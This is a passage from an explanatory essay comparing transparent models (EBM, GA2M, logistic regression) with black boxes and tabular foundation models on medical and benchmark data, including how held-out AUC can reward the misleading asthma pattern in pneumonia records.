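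Randomness also limits how well any model can do. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk of death and the other half a 15% risk, and the records contain nothing else that helps predict who will die. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUC of only 0.64. A single rule that separates the two halves reaches the same AUC, so a neural network could not do better.

In a small example from *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) trained an EBM to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and sex was its fourth most important input. When they retrained it with a penalty for flagging men and women at different rates, sex dropped to tenth place, but the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928.

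Under the argument's assumptions, a good simple model is likely but not guaranteed for a particular dataset, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time. The argument also applies only to models trained on real outcomes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a simplified copy of an existing black box usually loses accuracy, because the black box's predictions contain no randomness.

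### Results on medical records

The neural network's well-known lead over logistic regression, 0.86 to 0.77, came from the smaller pneumonia study. On the 14,199 hospital patients, its lead was only about 0.02. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared newer methods on those patients and on the much larger set of hospital readmissions. A random forest averages many decision trees, while boosted trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

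| Model | Type | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA2M | Transparent | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| GAM | Transparent | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | Transparent | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

On the pneumonia records, the GA2M's AUC was 0.014 higher than logistic regression's, which means it correctly ranked about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients. It also beat both black-box models. For readmissions, it correctly ranked 31 more pairs per 1,000 than logistic regression and was practically level with boosted trees. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from allowing individual variables to have curved effects, since the GAM, which has no pair terms, was already close to the GA2M.

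These figures need some caution. The pneumonia test set had about 470 deaths, so by a rough calculation each AUC could be off by about 0.02 in either direction. Differences between the models are more reliable because they were tested on the same patients, but the order of the top few could still be due to chance. The people who ran the comparison had also developed the GA2M. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a similar comparison, in which the EBM matches or beats a popular version of boosted trees on three public datasets, but it comes from the documentation of the EBM's own software.

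More recent studies have found similar results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on the American health survey and decided beforehand to treat an AUC difference of less than 0.005 as unimportant. After they removed the two inputs that gave away the diagnosis, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best model, a black box, scored 0.8440, so the black box ranked one more pair in 1,000 correctly. The EBM was statistically equivalent to eight of the other nine models and slightly better than the ninth. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model for this task, since removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, over ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

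The EBM was also faster. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate black box took 19 minutes.

Among the stroke models that Liu and Yang trained before planting their flaws, the logistic regression and the EBM both scored 0.794 for each outcome, the boosted trees 0.792, and the neural networks 0.789 and 0.791. The logistic regression used curves for age, blood pressure and hours since the stroke, so it was more flexible than a standard one. With only 25 inputs, and many unrecorded factors affecting deaths, a more complex model probably had little room to improve accuracy.

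### Benchmarks that favour black boxes

Results on collections of datasets from many fields are less favorable to Rudin's position. The strongest methods for tables of data are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, the network predicts new cases without a separate round of training.

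The first ranking in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, had tuned neural networks and boosted trees at the top. By October 2026, foundation models held all of the top ten places. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ranking of 99 entries. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with each dataset as a match. These are some of the results for the 38 datasets where the task is to predict a category, as it is for death or rearrest:

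| Entry | Type | Elo | Average shortfall from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19% |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | Transparent | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | Transparent | 1,070 | 32% |

The EBM came 53rd. The Elo ratings imply that LimiX-2 would beat it on about 97 datasets in 100 and that LightGBM would beat it on about 66. Elo counts every win equally, however small, so the last column better shows the size of the gap. It gives the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than that of the row's method. On this measure, the EBM is close to the boosted trees, and the foundation model is well ahead of both.

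If these averages applied to the pneumonia records, with error measured as 1 minus the AUC, boosted trees would beat the GA2M's AUC of 0.858 by about 0.005. LimiX-2 would reach about 0.88, ranking about 27 more pairs in 1,000 correctly than the GA2M. This gain would be roughly twice the GA2M's lead over logistic regression.

*TabTune* (2025) also finds that foundation models are 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, and that their predicted risks are closer to the actual rates. Cheng and colleagues report a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 142 datasets and includes tests on later records and on new groups. The best foundation model has a smaller lead over boosted trees there, but would still beat them on about 83% of datasets. BeyondArena's ranking does not include an EBM.

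These results seem to conflict with Rudin's claim in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on problems with random outcomes, such as crime and illness. The claim may still hold for many medical records, because the results are averaged over varied datasets, including some with little randomness, where a complex model can gain more accuracy. The heart study doesn't settle this, because the two foundation models it included, TabICL and TabPFN v2, have Elo ratings of 1,405 and 1,279 in the same table, close to the EBM's. Equal results for those models and the EBM are about what we would expect from the ranking, and they are little evidence about the models that now lead it.

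A developer can measure the gap on their own data. Rudin suggests using a black box as a baseline to see how much accuracy is available before deciding whether a transparent model is good enough. If the two differ by one pair in 1,000, there is little reason to accept the one nobody can read. A gap of 27 pairs in 1,000 would be harder to dismiss, and the developer would need to know which patients it affects.

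### Images, text and thousands of inputs

The argument for simple models is weakest for images. Rudin separates problems with random outcomes, such as predicting how a patient will fare from medical records, from problems where the input settles the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Randomness does not limit a complex model's accuracy on the second kind of problem, and neural networks dominate there. A short formula would not work for images anyway, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader.

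Rudin describes neural networks that keep part of the calculation visible. During training, such a network picks out typical parts of the images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of bird. It classifies a new photograph by how closely parts of the photograph resemble these examples. A person can see which parts it matched, but not how it decided they were alike. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train.

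The accuracy a concept bottleneck model gives up depends instead on how complete its list of named features is, because the model uses only those features to make its prediction about an image. Suppose a model for chest X-rays has "shadow on the lung" on its list, and that 600 of 1,000 patients with a shadow and no other listed feature have pneumonia, while the other 400 have old scars. The model must give all 1,000 the same answer, so it gets at most 600 right. An ordinary network that can distinguish scars from infections might get 900 right. Adding "scar" to the list would recover most of the loss, but somebody would have to think of it and label the training images.

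Even with a complete list, a reader can check only the step from features to label. The step from pixels to features is still a neural network. That network could learn to detect a shadow partly from the metal token that identifies the hospital, and the error would then affect the label.

Free text raises the same problem. A developer can turn a doctor's notes into named facts, such as whether the patient lives alone, and give those to an EBM, but the model can't use anything the facts leave out. The New York team built its model partly from dispatchers' notes in this way and found that simple methods were enough for that task.

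With thousands of inputs, a transparent model loses readability before it loses accuracy. The GA2M for hospital readmissions matched boosted trees, but it needed 4,456 terms. Developers who want a model that a doctor can read in full have to cut it down. In the 2020 study of intensive care in Münster, the cut-down model ranked 21 fewer pairs in 1,000 correctly, a bigger difference than between any two models in the pneumonia table.

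### Why the test rewards the asthma pattern

All of these comparisons measure accuracy on records held back from training. In the pneumonia data, the asthma patients in those records had received the same prompt treatment as the ones in the training set.

In the invented region, hospitals sent all 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care and 50 of them died, while 900 of the other 9,000 patients died. The AUC measures how often a model gives the higher risk to the patient who died, across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. In 855,000 of these pairs, only the survivor had asthma. In 405,000, only the patient who died had it. A model that treats asthma as protective ranks the first set correctly and the second set wrongly, which raises its AUC overall.

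| How the model treats asthma | AUC on held-back records |
|---|---|
| Lowers the risk | 0.526 |
| Makes no difference | 0.500 |
| Raises the risk, as it would at home | 0.474 |

A developer who chose by AUC would pick the model that sends asthma patients home, and testing on more patients would only make that choice look more certain. With 46 inputs, the differences in AUC would be much smaller, but the same model would still score better.

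When a doctor deletes the asthma term from a GA2M, the model's AUC falls a little on records that contain the asthma pattern, while a black box that has learned the pattern keeps its score. Some of a black box's lead over a transparent model may therefore come from patterns that a careful reader would have removed, but the AUC can't show how much.

Testing a model on later patients won't reveal a pattern created by medical habits if doctors keep treating people the same way. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, unchanged, to the 2023 survey, and the AUCs fell by less than 0.002. That is good evidence that the models will keep predicting well, but a model with such a pattern would have passed the same test. A test at another hospital would reveal the asthma pattern only if that hospital treated asthma patients differently.

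The ethicists who put accuracy first can reply that they ask for trials that measure patients' health. They would also say that the pneumonia records could support only predictions under usual care, so nobody should have used them to decide who could go home. A trial could have exposed the fault, but it might have needed to be large. Suppose a trial in the invented region gave 1,000 patients usual care and let the model decide for another 1,000. About 95 patients would die in the first group and 110 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 100 asthma patients in each group, 5 would die under usual care and 20 under the model. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers would see it only if they counted the asthma patients separately.
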